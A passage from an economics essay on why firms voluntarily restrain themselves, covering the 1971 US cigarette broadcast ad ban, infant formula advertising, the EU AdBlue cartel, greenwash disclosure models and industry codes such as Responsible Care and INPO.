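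All this assumes that the firms as a group gain nothing from advertising, which Motta (2011), in *Advertising bans*, considers unusual. Cigarette and alcohol advertising mostly builds brand image. Smokers attached to a brand are less likely to switch to a cheaper one, so every firm can charge more. If price competition without advertising cut each firm's profit to 45 million, the firms would rather keep advertising and earn 50 million each. In Motta's model, a ban raises profits only if the products would differ greatly even without advertising and if advertising attracts hardly anyone except rivals' customers. Motta also notes that companies and trade associations are often the main opponents of advertising bans.

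Some advertising informs buyers about prices, and firms that give it up together may be able to charge more straight away. Motta cites research that found higher prices for eyeglasses in American states that banned opticians from advertising.

### American cigarettes leave television

The American cigarette industry of the 1960s resembled the two firms in the example. *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979) reports that six firms had over 99% of the market. They made about one and a half cents per pack, so a one-cent price cut would have cost a firm two-thirds of its profit. They competed through advertising instead, about 70% of it on television and radio. Frank Saunders, a Philip Morris executive, said in 1971 that the main purpose of television advertising was to get smokers to switch brands. Cigarette companies had an obvious interest in saying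 this, but *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand.

This contest became more expensive after the US surgeon general reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964. The industry adopted an advertising code that year, but the code did not limit spending. From 1964 to 1971, the firms spent over $60 million a year more on advertising than from 1956 to 1963, an increase of about half, while Americans were smoking less.

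Cigarette commercials then began to trigger free advertising against smoking. In December 1966, John Banzhaf asked a New York television station for free time to answer its cigarette commercials, according to a court opinion published by Justia. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, ruled the next year that stations carrying the commercials had to present the other side too. From 1968 to 1970, stations gave anti-smoking groups airtime worth about $50 million a year. According to Tremblay and Tremblay's *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, they had to run one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette advertisements. Consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year in those three years, compared with 1.6% a year for 1964 to 1970 as a whole.

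Stations had to run these messages only as long as any of the firms advertised on television, so no firm could end them by withdrawing on its own. The messages therefore gave the firms a further reason to withdraw together.

Investors could see the benefit in advance. Doron describes a 1968 report by the stockbroker Smith, Barney, which estimated that a ban on broadcast advertising would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard.

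In July 1969, Joseph Cullman of the Tobacco Institute, a trade association, told the Senate that tobacco firms were willing to stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970, or sooner if broadcasters released them from their contracts. Their only condition was an exemption from antitrust law, because a joint withdrawal might count as collusion. They rejected both the broadcasters' plan to phase out the commercials over four years and the 1971 date proposed by the Federal Trade Commission.

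Congress passed a law instead, and cigarette commercials ended on 2 January 1971. That was a few months later than the firms had offered to stop, but the government would now enforce the restraint for them. The companies that asked a court to block the ban in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971) were six radio station owners, who stood to lose the advertising revenue.

The firms' hurry fits the collusion explanation, since a firm that was only giving in to pressure would presumably have preferred a slow phase-out. But the firms were also under pressure, and they may have acted partly to pre-empt a law. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising and health education in West Germany, cites an internal industry memo of a 1969 meeting. According to the memo, West German manufacturers were willing to give up television advertising if the pressure for a law became too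 great.

### What happened after the ban

Cigarette consumption per person rose only slightly after the ban in 1971 and later began to fall again. Total sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban, and Doron concludes that the industry thrived because of it. Doron's comparison exaggerates the change because it uses total sales after the ban but consumption per person before it, and the population was growing.

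The loss of the free anti-smoking messages is a plausible reason for the rise. Stations could still broadcast them but were under much less pressure to. The FCC had ruled that stations could run the messages without giving the industry time to reply, and the Tobacco Institute and several manufacturers challenged that ruling in court. They lost, according to another opinion on Justia, but the challenge suggests they thought the messages were hurting sales.

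Economists disagree about whether the ban also affected smoking through prices. Motta mentions a 1981 study that attributed the higher consumption to lower advertising costs, which made cigarettes cheaper. Tremblay and Tremblay argue instead that a ban reduces competition and raises prices, so people smoke less.

The firms did save money at first. Doron reports that they spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that their spending over the next five years stayed below its 1964–71 average. But Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, finds that spending passed its pre-ban level within five years. Qi had the advantage of company data that tobacco lawsuits later made public. In Qi's model, continued competition between the firms accounts for 74% of the rebound, and learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media, for the other 26%.

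If Qi is right, the ban mostly shifted competition to print, coupons and payments to shops. In the example of the two cigarette makers, if the saving of 10 million a year lasts only five years, it is worth about 38 million today instead of 100 million. A partial ban may also do little for public health. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, compared countries and found that comprehensive advertising bans cut tobacco consumption by about 6%, while limited ones had little effect.

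There is better evidence that the ban protected established brands. Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand because they were no longer learning about new brands and trying them. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had made the firms compete less. Gallet likewise found that advertising had stimulated competition before 1971.

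These studies compare periods before and after the restraint, and other things changed in the same years. Low-tar cigarettes, for example, grew from less than 1% of the market in the late 1960s to about 16% in 1976, even though firms could not use broadcast advertising to promote them. Established firms could evidently still launch successful brands, though a new company would have found it harder. Holak and Reddy also found that smokers had become more sensitive to price, which would have limited how much the established firms could charge.

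### The dispute over share prices

If the ban made cigarette firms more valuable, their shares should have risen when investors learned it was coming. An event study tests this by estimating how much the shares would normally have moved that day, given the rest of the market. It treats the difference between the actual and estimated moves, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. For example, if cigarette shares usually move in line with the market but rise by 3% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is 2%, a gain of 100 million for an industry worth 5 billion.

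Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin used this method in 1988 and concluded that the ban had benefited the industry. Lamdin (1999) re-examined the ban in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, paying particular attention to how such tests should work, and found no benefit.

Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, studied the daily returns of five cigarette firms on 23 dates of important regulatory news between 1964 and 1971. They estimate that anti-smoking policies cost the industry about $1.5 billion. That total also covers measures such as health warnings, so it doesn't settle the argument about the broadcasting ban. The ban could have been profitable for the firms while the other policies cost them more.

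Event studies can give different answers depending on which dates a researcher chooses, because investors learn about a law gradually. If they already saw an 80% chance of the ban before Congress voted, the vote would move the firms' market value by only a fifth of what the ban was worth to them. A rise of 100 million would then mean a total benefit of 500 million. If investors had feared a much harsher law, shares could rise on news of the ban even if it would cost the firms money.

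An earlier episode more clearly supports the idea that cigarette firms gain when they stop attacking one another. In the early 1950s, some of them used "fear advertising", which played on smokers' health worries to sell one brand over another. Scheraga and Calfee (1996) found in *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* that these campaigns lowered the firms' market value. Share prices recovered when the campaigns stopped, at about the time the FTC prohibited such claims, and the large firms gained most.

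### Infant formula sold through doctors

American makers of infant formula stopped advertising to the public for half a century, though no law required it. In the nineteenth century, they had advertised to both mothers and doctors. Many doctors objected, because bottle-fed babies died much more often than breast-fed ones and parents could easily prepare formula wrongly. *Physicians, Formula Companies, and Advertising* (Greer and Apple, 1991) traces the change to 1912, when Mead Johnson began promoting a milk additive only to doctors. The packages had no instructions, so a mother had to ask her doctor, and the company's prescription forms included a reminder of when to bring the baby back. The product sold well, and other firms copied the policy.

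The American Medical Association (AMA) turned this custom into a rule in 1932. Formula makers that wanted its seal of acceptance could no longer give feeding instructions to the public. Horlick's refused to comply, so the AMA withdrew the seal, and the company could no longer advertise in AMA journals or many others in medicine. Doctors then used its products less for infants, although Greer and Apple caution that the company's later demise in the United States had other causes too.

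Doctors punished formula makers that broke the rule, and could do so because mothers followed their advice. The makers therefore did not have to punish each other, as the two cigarette makers would. The arrangement also brought patients back to their doctors. Mead Johnson told doctors in a 1930 advertisement that its motive was "enlightened self-interest", not altruism.

By 1988, Americans were spending $1.6 billion a year on infant formula, and Abbott and Bristol-Myers, which owned Mead Johnson, had almost the whole market. Nestlé had been out of that market since the 1940s. After buying Carnation, whose evaporated milk many parents remembered from childhood, it launched two formulas in June 1988 and advertised one of them, Good Nature, on television. A newcomer lacked the established firms' close ties to doctors and hospitals, so it had more to gain from reaching parents directly.

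Nestlé soon had 2–4% of the market. Bristol-Myers then abandoned the restraint too by supplying a formula that the baby-food company Gerber advertised on television in 1989. Gerber's campaign also included coupons and free samples for 1.6 million new mothers. The American Academy of Pediatrics retaliated by refusing $760,000 in contributions that Mead Johnson and Gerber had pledged.

The doctors had serious reasons to keep the restraint. The Academy told the Senate in 1990 that advertising to the public would discourage breast-feeding, interfere with doctors' advice, confuse parents with exaggerated claims and make formula more expensive. The World Health Organization's 1981 code also opposed such advertising, after formula was suspected of contributing to infant deaths in poor countries. Nestlé itself exaggerated when it promoted its other formula, Good Start, as hypoallergenic, since some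 babies had severe allergic reactions to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Should Baby Formula Be Advertised?* reports that nine state attorneys general found that the studies Nestlé cited did not support its claims.

But the established firms were already promoting formula to mothers indirectly, by giving hospitals free samples to pass on to women who had just given birth. Carnation, which did not give out samples, cited research suggesting that they shortened breast-feeding and influenced which brand mothers later chose. Carnation had an interest in saying so, but doctors also had an interest in the existing system, because formula makers paid for pediatric research, conferences and social events. Greer and Apple note that the Academy's statement did not mention the threat to this money.

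The FTC began to investigate after the heads of food programmes for low-income families complained that formula makers had raised their prices at the same time. The Los Angeles Times' *Infant-Formula Makers Face Price-Fixing Probe* reports that the agency was studying whether the voluntary advertising ban made it easier to keep prices high. The Academy had argued that advertising would raise prices. Advertising could lower prices or raise them, depending on whether it compared prices or built brand loyalty.

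In June 1992, the FTC accused Abbott, Mead Johnson and American Home Products, a smaller formula maker, of antitrust violations. Citeline's *FTC Infant Formula Suit Charging Abbott With Restricting Consumer Advertising* reports that Mead Johnson and American Home Products settled by agreeing to give 3.6 million pounds of formula to a federal food programme for women and young children. Abbott settled the advertising case against it in 1993 without having to pay anything. Nestlé also sued Abbott and Mead Johnson that year, alleging they had conspired with the Academy to keep it out of the market.

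Abbott agreed not to work with competitors to restrict advertising to consumers, and not to ask others, such as a doctors' group, to press a competitor to limit its advertising. Abbott could still choose on its own not to advertise, lobby the government, exchange safety information with other firms and support restrictions on false or deceptive advertising. The settlements did not establish whether the doctors' health argument was sincere or whether the restraint had raised prices.

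### A safety pact or a cartel

Firms' profits alone don't show whether a pact between them is good for anyone else. Suppose the two firms in the cigarette example were carmakers deciding whether to make their exhausts cleaner than the law requires. Each might earn 50 million if both did it, 60 million if neither did, and 70 million if it did so alone and attracted its rival's customers. The carmakers would have the same reason as the cigarette makers to make a pact, but a pact not to clean up their exhausts would leave the air dirtier.

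The European Commission found a similar pact among German carmakers. Diesel cars can reduce their emissions of harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. The Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) describes how Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged information about how much AdBlue they expected cars to use. A carmaker that knew its rivals were not planning to clean their exhaust better than the law required had less reason to do so itself.

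The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in July 2021. Volkswagen's share was about €500 million and BMW's about €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All the firms admitted taking part, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021).

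The decision was the Commission's first against a cartel that only restricted technical development. Volkswagen objected that the Commission had never before treated technical cooperation as an antitrust violation, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. The fines already included a 20% reduction for every carmaker, as Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* reports. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that the Commission did not determine whether the cars met the emission standards or did better. The Commission considered the conduct capable of restricting competition by its nature, so it did not need to measure how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been.

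The carmakers had cooperated on much else, and the Commission's competition department explained in a letter to them why it would not pursue the rest:

| What the carmakers worked on together | Department's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AdBlue tank sizes and refill distances | Illegal | Could limit competition to clean better |
| A standard filler neck | No objection | Drivers can use any bottle or pump |
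| Minimum quality for parts | No objection | Each firm can set stricter requirements |
| Software that controls the dose | No objection | Each firm adapts it to its own cars |
| Warnings to refill the tank | No objection | Buyers don't seem to choose a car for these |
| A common position on future laws | No objection | It only tries to influence legislation |

Competitors can agree on a minimum standard more safely than on a maximum, because each remains free to do better. The letter also allowed the carmakers to plan a network of AdBlue pumps, as long as they shared only anonymous, combined data about demand. European and American regulators took a similar view of lobbying and left both the carmakers and Abbott free to do it.

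The problem with this test is that voluntary restraint often sets a maximum. If all carmakers agreed to cap their cars at 180 km/h, they would set a minimum safety standard but also a maximum speed, and some buyers would lose a feature they were willing to pay for. Unlike the agreement on AdBlue tanks, which limited something that reduces harm to others, a speed cap limits something that can increase that harm. Competition authorities can distinguish the two only if they consider people who are not buying the cars.

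### The case for letting rivals coordinate

A strict antitrust rule can prevent restraint that would benefit the public. None of the five snack makers could afford to be the only one to stop advertising to children, but a pact that took effect once all five had signed would have reduced each firm's expected cost from 20 million to 13 million. If the firms cannot legally make such a pact, children will go on seeing the advertisements until a law stops them. That law may never pass, or may permit too much. Under the Amazon soy moratorium, for example, traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared forest land, even if farmers had cleared it legally.

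European law allows some agreements of this kind. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* explains that competitors may cooperate on sustainability when this is good for competition, but must not use it as cover for a cartel. The law can also exempt an agreement that restricts competition if it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market.

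Whether a pact between firms is judged beneficial depends largely on whose benefit counts. Suppose a pact removes features that buyers value at 30 million a year but spares other people 50 million a year in harm. The pact makes society 20 million better off, even before counting the firms' profits, but it fails a test that considers only the buyers. Supporters of coordination would also count the people spared harm.

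Firms choose which restraints to propose, and they have most reason to propose the ones that soften competition. The formula makers could point to a real health concern, but their restraint also made it harder for a new rival to enter. An authority that accepted every good cause would have to estimate both the public benefit and the cost to buyers, mostly from information the firms supplied.

It can at least ask whether a milder restriction would do. The formula makers could have agreed not to make exaggerated claims, and Abbott's settlement still allowed such an agreement. But that would not have answered the doctors' main concern, because even truthful advertising can persuade a mother to stop breast-feeding earlier.

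Firms can also ask for permission publicly, as the cigarette makers did in 1969 when they sought an antitrust exemption. A public request lets legislators and critics examine the restraint before it starts, which they could not do with the carmakers' private talks. But scrutiny does not guarantee a good result. Congress passed the cigarette bill even after three members of the House of Representatives warned that it was "sweeping carte blanche protection for a particular industry".

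## The sceptical explanation: many promises give up little

The explanations so far depend on restraint costing a firm money that someone else pays back, but sceptics doubt that it costs much. At 10% interest, a practice that earns 10 million a year indefinitely is worth 100 million today, but a promise to stop it can cost far less. If new technology was going to end the practice in two years anyway, the firm gives up only about 17 million. If it can recover four-fifths of the lost profit through a similar practice that the promise doesn't cover, it gives up 20 million. If nobody checks whether it has stopped, it may carry on and give up nothing.

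Sceptics see no great puzzle in why firms make promises that give up little, since even a small reward makes them worthwhile. They care less about whether a firm kept its promise than about whether the promise changed its behaviour. If pollution falls at firms that promised to cut it, that proves little without a comparison with similar firms that made no promise.

### Promising what would have happened anyway

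A firm that chooses what to give up will choose what it will miss least. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes documents in which the industry's representatives discuss that choice. In 2000, when Lebanon's health ministry was considering an advertising ban, they planned to work out which marketing practices they "may be willing to concede, preferably voluntarily", hoping to settle the matter for many years.

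Some firms also take credit for obeying the law. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) repeat an example from a 2003 list of the worst offenders. The cruise company Royal Caribbean advertised its advanced wastewater treatment, but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law set the strictest standards in the industry.

A firm can also count past progress towards its promise. Suppose a factory released 100 tonnes of a chemical in 1988 and 80 tonnes in 1991. If it promises in 1991 to halve its 1988 releases, it has already made two-fifths of the cut.

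The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a baseline of this kind in its 33/50 programme. In 1991, it began asking companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. The EPA offered them publicity and certificates but did not penalise companies that refused or dropped out (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*). Companies did not have to set a numerical target.

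Releases of the listed chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for other chemicals that factories had to report, and the country reached the 50% goal a year early. The gap of 20 percentage points does not measure the programme's effect, because the list included carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which American law was already phasing out to protect the ozone layer. Companies would have had to replace them whether or not they joined the programme.

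Vidovic and Khanna looked for the programme's effect by comparing plants that had made their own commitments to the EPA with plants that had not. All 2,034 plants belonged to companies that had joined the programme. The plants with commitments tended to be the bigger polluters, but they did not cut their releases more than comparable plants without commitments. Vidovic and Khanna conclude that the reductions probably had other causes.

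Their comparison could miss an effect that reached all of a company's plants. If headquarters responded to the programme by ordering every plant to cut its releases by a tenth, plants with and without commitments would improve equally, and the programme would seem to have had no effect. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that studies of whole companies have had mixed results, and that another study of plants, by Bi and Khanna, found a significant reduction among participants. The programme may therefore have caused part of the 42% fall, but the evidence does not show that it caused all of it.

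### Joining a code to hide among better firms

A code without penalties can attract the firms with the most to hide. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, and 30 already run clean plants. Joining a code costs 1 million a year in fees and paperwork, and meeting its standards would cost a dirty firm another 4 million. Public goodwill is worth 6 million a year to a firm that everyone knows is clean. But the public cannot tell members apart, so each member receives goodwill worth 6 million multiplied by the share of members that are clean.

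If only the clean firms joined, each would gain 5 million a year after paying for membership. A dirty firm could then join, change nothing and gain almost as much. Once all 100 firms have joined, the goodwill is worth only 1.8 million to each member. A dirty firm still gains 0.8 million by belonging, but each clean firm's gain has fallen from 5 million to the same amount.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen". Without a code, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A shared code makes firms look alike. It also gives them some protection after an accident, because a member can argue that it followed accepted industry practice.

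King and Lenox tested the idea on Responsible Care, the chemical industry association's compulsory safety programme. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes arise in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

Responsible Care, which began in 1989, included more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a member had to cut. One code required continuing reductions in waste, which a firm could in principle achieve by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and reported it to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled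 a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the EPA. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than comparable firms were more likely to be members, as the sceptics would expect. But so were large and well-known firms and those that depended most on chemicals, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Some members may therefore have joined because they wanted the whole industry to improve.

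Plants owned by Responsible Care members did not improve faster than those of other firms, and some tests suggest that they improved more slowly. The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could truthfully report large reductions. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have contributed to this by drawing critics' attention to firms that had not joined.

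Members could look worse than they were if they reported their releases more carefully than other firms did. They might also have improved in ways these figures do not capture, such as emergency planning. But even after allowing for dirtier firms' tendency to join, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001, relative to similar plants outside the programme. Plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

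### Defining the promise narrowly

A firm can keep a promise and still give up little if the promise covers only a small part of what the firm does. *Harmful Marketing* reports that American alcohol companies have promised not to advertise where people under the legal drinking age make up more than 28.4% of the audience. Suppose a football match has 10 million viewers, 20% of them under age, and a teenage drama has 1 million viewers, 60% of them under age. The promise rules out advertising during the drama, which reaches 600,000 under-age viewers, but allows it during the match, which reaches 2 million.

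The limit is easy to defend as a way of sparing adults from restrictions meant for children, since a ban on advertising to any audience that included children would rule out almost all television. But the programmes companies give up are the ones where they have the fewest legal customers, and so the least to lose. *Harmful Marketing* adds that nobody independent monitors or enforces the alcohol codes, and that companies often disregard them.

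American food companies use a similar limit in the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, the pledge they adopted in 2006. Members promise either not to advertise to children or to advertise to them only foods that meet certain nutrition standards. The pledge covers only programmes with a large enough share of children in the audience, so a family show can fall outside it even if millions of children watch. For the first several years, each company chose its own nutrition standards. A cereal maker whose products contained 12 grams of sugar per serving could set its limit at 12 grams.

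Food advertising during American children's programmes has fallen steeply since then, but most of the food advertisements children now see on television run during other programmes. Children have also moved from television to online video, which gives food companies less reason to advertise on children's channels. The pledge may have caused some of the decline, but the decline alone does not show how much.

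Premier League clubs have likewise given up gambling sponsors on the front of their shirts but not on the sleeves. A narrow promise can still be worth having if what it covers is especially harmful, or if firms cannot easily find a substitute. Judging this requires measuring the whole activity, not just the part the firm promised to stop.

West Germany's Federal Cartel Office applied a test of this kind in the mid-1960s, when cigarette makers proposed to restrict advertising that appealed to young people. *Inhaling Democracy* recounts that the office objected because the companies did not plan to reduce their total spending on advertising. The office argued that if the agreement would not reduce the industry's profits, it would not reduce smoking either and could not count as a health measure. That test may be too strict, because firms could spend as much as before while reaching fewer teenagers.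 But it would rule out a promise that only moved advertising elsewhere.

### Disclosing only the good news

Firms can also be selective in what they report. Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary register where companies could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from individual projects without giving their total emissions. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Kim and Lyon on electricity companies between 1995 and 2003. Companies that used the register reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, whereas those that did not use it cut their emissions.

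The reports were legal and could all have been accurate. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as this kind of selective disclosure, in which a firm publishes good news about its environmental or social record and withholds the bad. They modelled what happens when activists try to punish it.

Suppose a firm has two environmental projects. Each success adds 10 million to its market value, and a failure adds nothing. Everyone will eventually learn the results, but the managers have a 50% chance of learning each one early. They can disclose only what they can prove, so they can't lie, but they can withhold results. Investors know how often the firm's projects usually succeed, but not which results the managers have already seen.

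The managers now learn that one project has succeeded and the other has failed. The table shows how the firm's value, in millions, depends on what they disclose if investors expect them to hide failures whenever they can.

| What the managers disclose | Firm whose projects succeed 80% of the time | Firm whose projects succeed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 10 | 10 |
| Only the success | 16.7 | 11.1 |
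| Nothing | 13.3 | 2.2 |

Investors take into account that managers hide failures. Of every ten projects at the stronger firm, managers learn early that four have succeeded and one has failed. They disclose only the four successes, which leaves six undisclosed projects. One is the hidden failure, and the other five have results the managers don't yet know. Four of those five will succeed, so investors see a two-in-three chance that an undisclosed project is a success, and value it at 6.7 million. At the weaker firm, the chance is only one in nine. Both firms do best by announcing successes and hiding failures.

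Now suppose activists investigate any firm that announces only a success. They have a one-in-five chance of proving that it hid a failure, and would then run a campaign that costs it 30 million. The expected penalty is 6 million, so announcing only the success is worth 10.7 million to the stronger firm and 5.1 million to the weaker one. The weaker firm does better by disclosing both results, which is worth 10 million. The stronger firm does best by disclosing nothing, even after investors come to expect this and lower their valuation of it slightly, to 12.7 million, when it stays silent.

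The threat ends greenwash at both firms, but the public learns less about the stronger one. Silence does that firm little harm because investors assume that its undisclosed projects are probably going well. They assume the opposite about the weaker firm, so it needs to publicise its success even if it must also admit its failure. Lyon and Maxwell warn activists that some firms will "clam up", especially those that usually perform well but don't know all their own results.

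If the stronger firm's managers had a 90% chance of learning each result early, investors would treat silence as a sign of bad news and value the silent firm at only 5.7 million. The firm would then disclose both results about four times out of five and hide the failure the rest of the time. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for governments to encourage firms to keep better track of their environmental impact. In their model, firms have no reason to do so on their own, because a manager with bad news benefits if investors think he may not know it.

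In the model, activists punish firms for hypocrisy rather than for pollution. Lyon and Maxwell think this is realistic. At a 2002 summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for advertising its renewable energy while it continued to explore for oil. Exxon, which had openly questioned climate change for years, attracted less attention. Many managers responsible for social programmes told another researcher in interviews that they avoided publicising the programmes for fear of seeming self-serving.

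Some evidence supports the other half of the prediction, that pressure makes weaker firms disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell cite research on the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which investors ask companies to report their emissions. That research found that companies in industries such as oil and electricity were more likely than others to disclose in response to shareholder resolutions. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* summarises later work by Lyon, which found that growing companies and those seeking approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record.

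The model also complicates the sceptics' case. If some of the better firms don't publicise their restraint, companies that advertise theirs will seem to give up less than restrained firms as a whole.

### The cigarette code of 1964

In 1964, nine American cigarette manufacturers agreed to an advertising code, which TIME described as a clear attempt to forestall or soften controls by the Federal Trade Commission. Models had to be at least 25 and look it, athletes could no longer endorse cigarettes, and advertisements could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. On paper, the code was enforceable, since an administrator from outside the industry could veto any advertisement and impose fines of up to $100,000.

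The fines were small relative to the companies' advertising budgets. According to *TIME*, the industry spent about $200 million a year on general advertising, or $22 million for the average firm, so even the largest fine was less than half a percent of the average firm's yearly advertising budget. The veto, which the companies gave to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, was potentially more powerful. But the code's limits were difficult to interpret and enforce, according to a reference entry from EBSCO.

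*Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) quotes Meyner as saying in December 1964 that he had required changes to most of the advertisements he had seen, which covered more than 150 brands. Pontius, who had worked in advertising, compared advertisements from just before and just after the code took effect in January 1965. Those for Pall Mall and Lucky Strike were essentially the same. Kent's advertisements dropped the filter name "Micronite", Viceroy's dropped "Deep-Weave", and Philip Morris Multifilter became Philip Morris Filter. Salem's advertisements went from promising a softness that "freshens your taste" to offering a taste that was "Springtime fresh".

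The code also left smokers with less information for comparing brands. American Tobacco had been printing the tar and nicotine content of its Carlton cigarettes on the packet and in advertisements. To comply with Meyner's reading of the code, it removed the figures and advertised Carlton as "light" and "mild" instead. The company's president said the figures had met an obvious demand.

Pontius concluded that the code had not changed the main thrust of cigarette advertising. That comparison covers only the code's early period, and the code seems to have weakened afterwards. Richards, Tye and Fischer reviewed its first 32 years in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* and found that companies regularly violated its main provisions. The industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting it, and left it out when it revised the code in 1990. It still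 cited the code as evidence that it advertised responsibly.

A referee is therefore not enough if the firms can remove him. Meyner's authority came from the companies whose advertisements he judged, and they needed him less once the immediate threat of regulation had passed.

### Codes with inspectors and real penalties

Defenders of self-regulation reply that a code can change what firms do if someone can detect and punish members that don't follow it. In the example of the 100 firms, a dirty member saves 4 million a year by ignoring the code. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching it each year, a penalty of 16 million would remove the temptation. Expulsion would cost the firm only the 0.8 million a year it gains from membership, which is far too little to deter it. Associations often cannot impose penalties much harsher than expulsion, because antitrust law limits how far competitors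 may punish one another.

In 2002, an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's research by telling the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, the programme required members to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with other chemical firms before and after certification began, and found no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136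 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. But these results count against the idea that inspection works without a serious penalty.

The industry's own figures do not establish what Responsible Care has achieved. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise since the same year, along with a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting. The council's *Protecting the Environment* mentions changes in the scope and collection of the data. Even if the data were consistent, measuring the programme's effect would require a comparison with non-members.

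Defenders have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, teams that include experts from other companies' plants inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives learn one another's grades, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. A poor grade can also make insurance more expensive.

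If an operator still fails to improve, the institute can take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants. King and Lenox report that the institute had done so twice by the time they wrote. The commission can then inspect the plant itself, and in one of those cases it ordered a shutdown. An idle plant loses its revenue but still has most of its costs, so this threat is far more serious than a $100,000 fine.

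Each operator also has a strong interest in how the others behave, because an accident at one plant can bring stricter rules and public opposition for all of them. American law requires all operators to contribute to compensation if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. If a serious accident anywhere would cost every operator 1 billion, and one careless operator adds a percentage point to the yearly chance of it, that carelessness costs each of the others an expected 10 million a year. This gives them good reason to send their best engineers to help.

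Operators also gave up little by helping each other. When the institute began, most were regulated utilities that sold power in separate areas, so an operator that improved another's plant did not lose customers to it. A chemical firm that shares a better process, by contrast, may be helping a direct competitor.

King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute and considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But all American nuclear operators belong to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", so some of the improvement might have come from federal regulation alone.

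## Does restraint pay, or do owners and managers bear the cost?

Sceptics doubt that restrained firms give up much. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) objected to restraint that is costly, because managers are then spending other people's money. Owners pay if it lowers profits, customers if it raises prices, and staff if it lowers wages.

Friedman compared this to a tax. Managers decide whom to tax, how much to take and what to do with the proceeds, although nobody elected them. They may also use the money badly, since running a company well doesn't make them experts on social problems. A manager who holds down prices to fight inflation, for example, may only leave customers with more to spend on other things. Friedman doubted that such managers would last, because owners can dismiss them and customers can switch to less scrupulous firms.

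Milton Friedman did not object to people who run their own business giving up their own profit. He also thought companies often used social responsibility as a "cloak" for self-interest. For example, a large employer that improves its town may find it easier to recruit staff, in which case its owners lose nothing.

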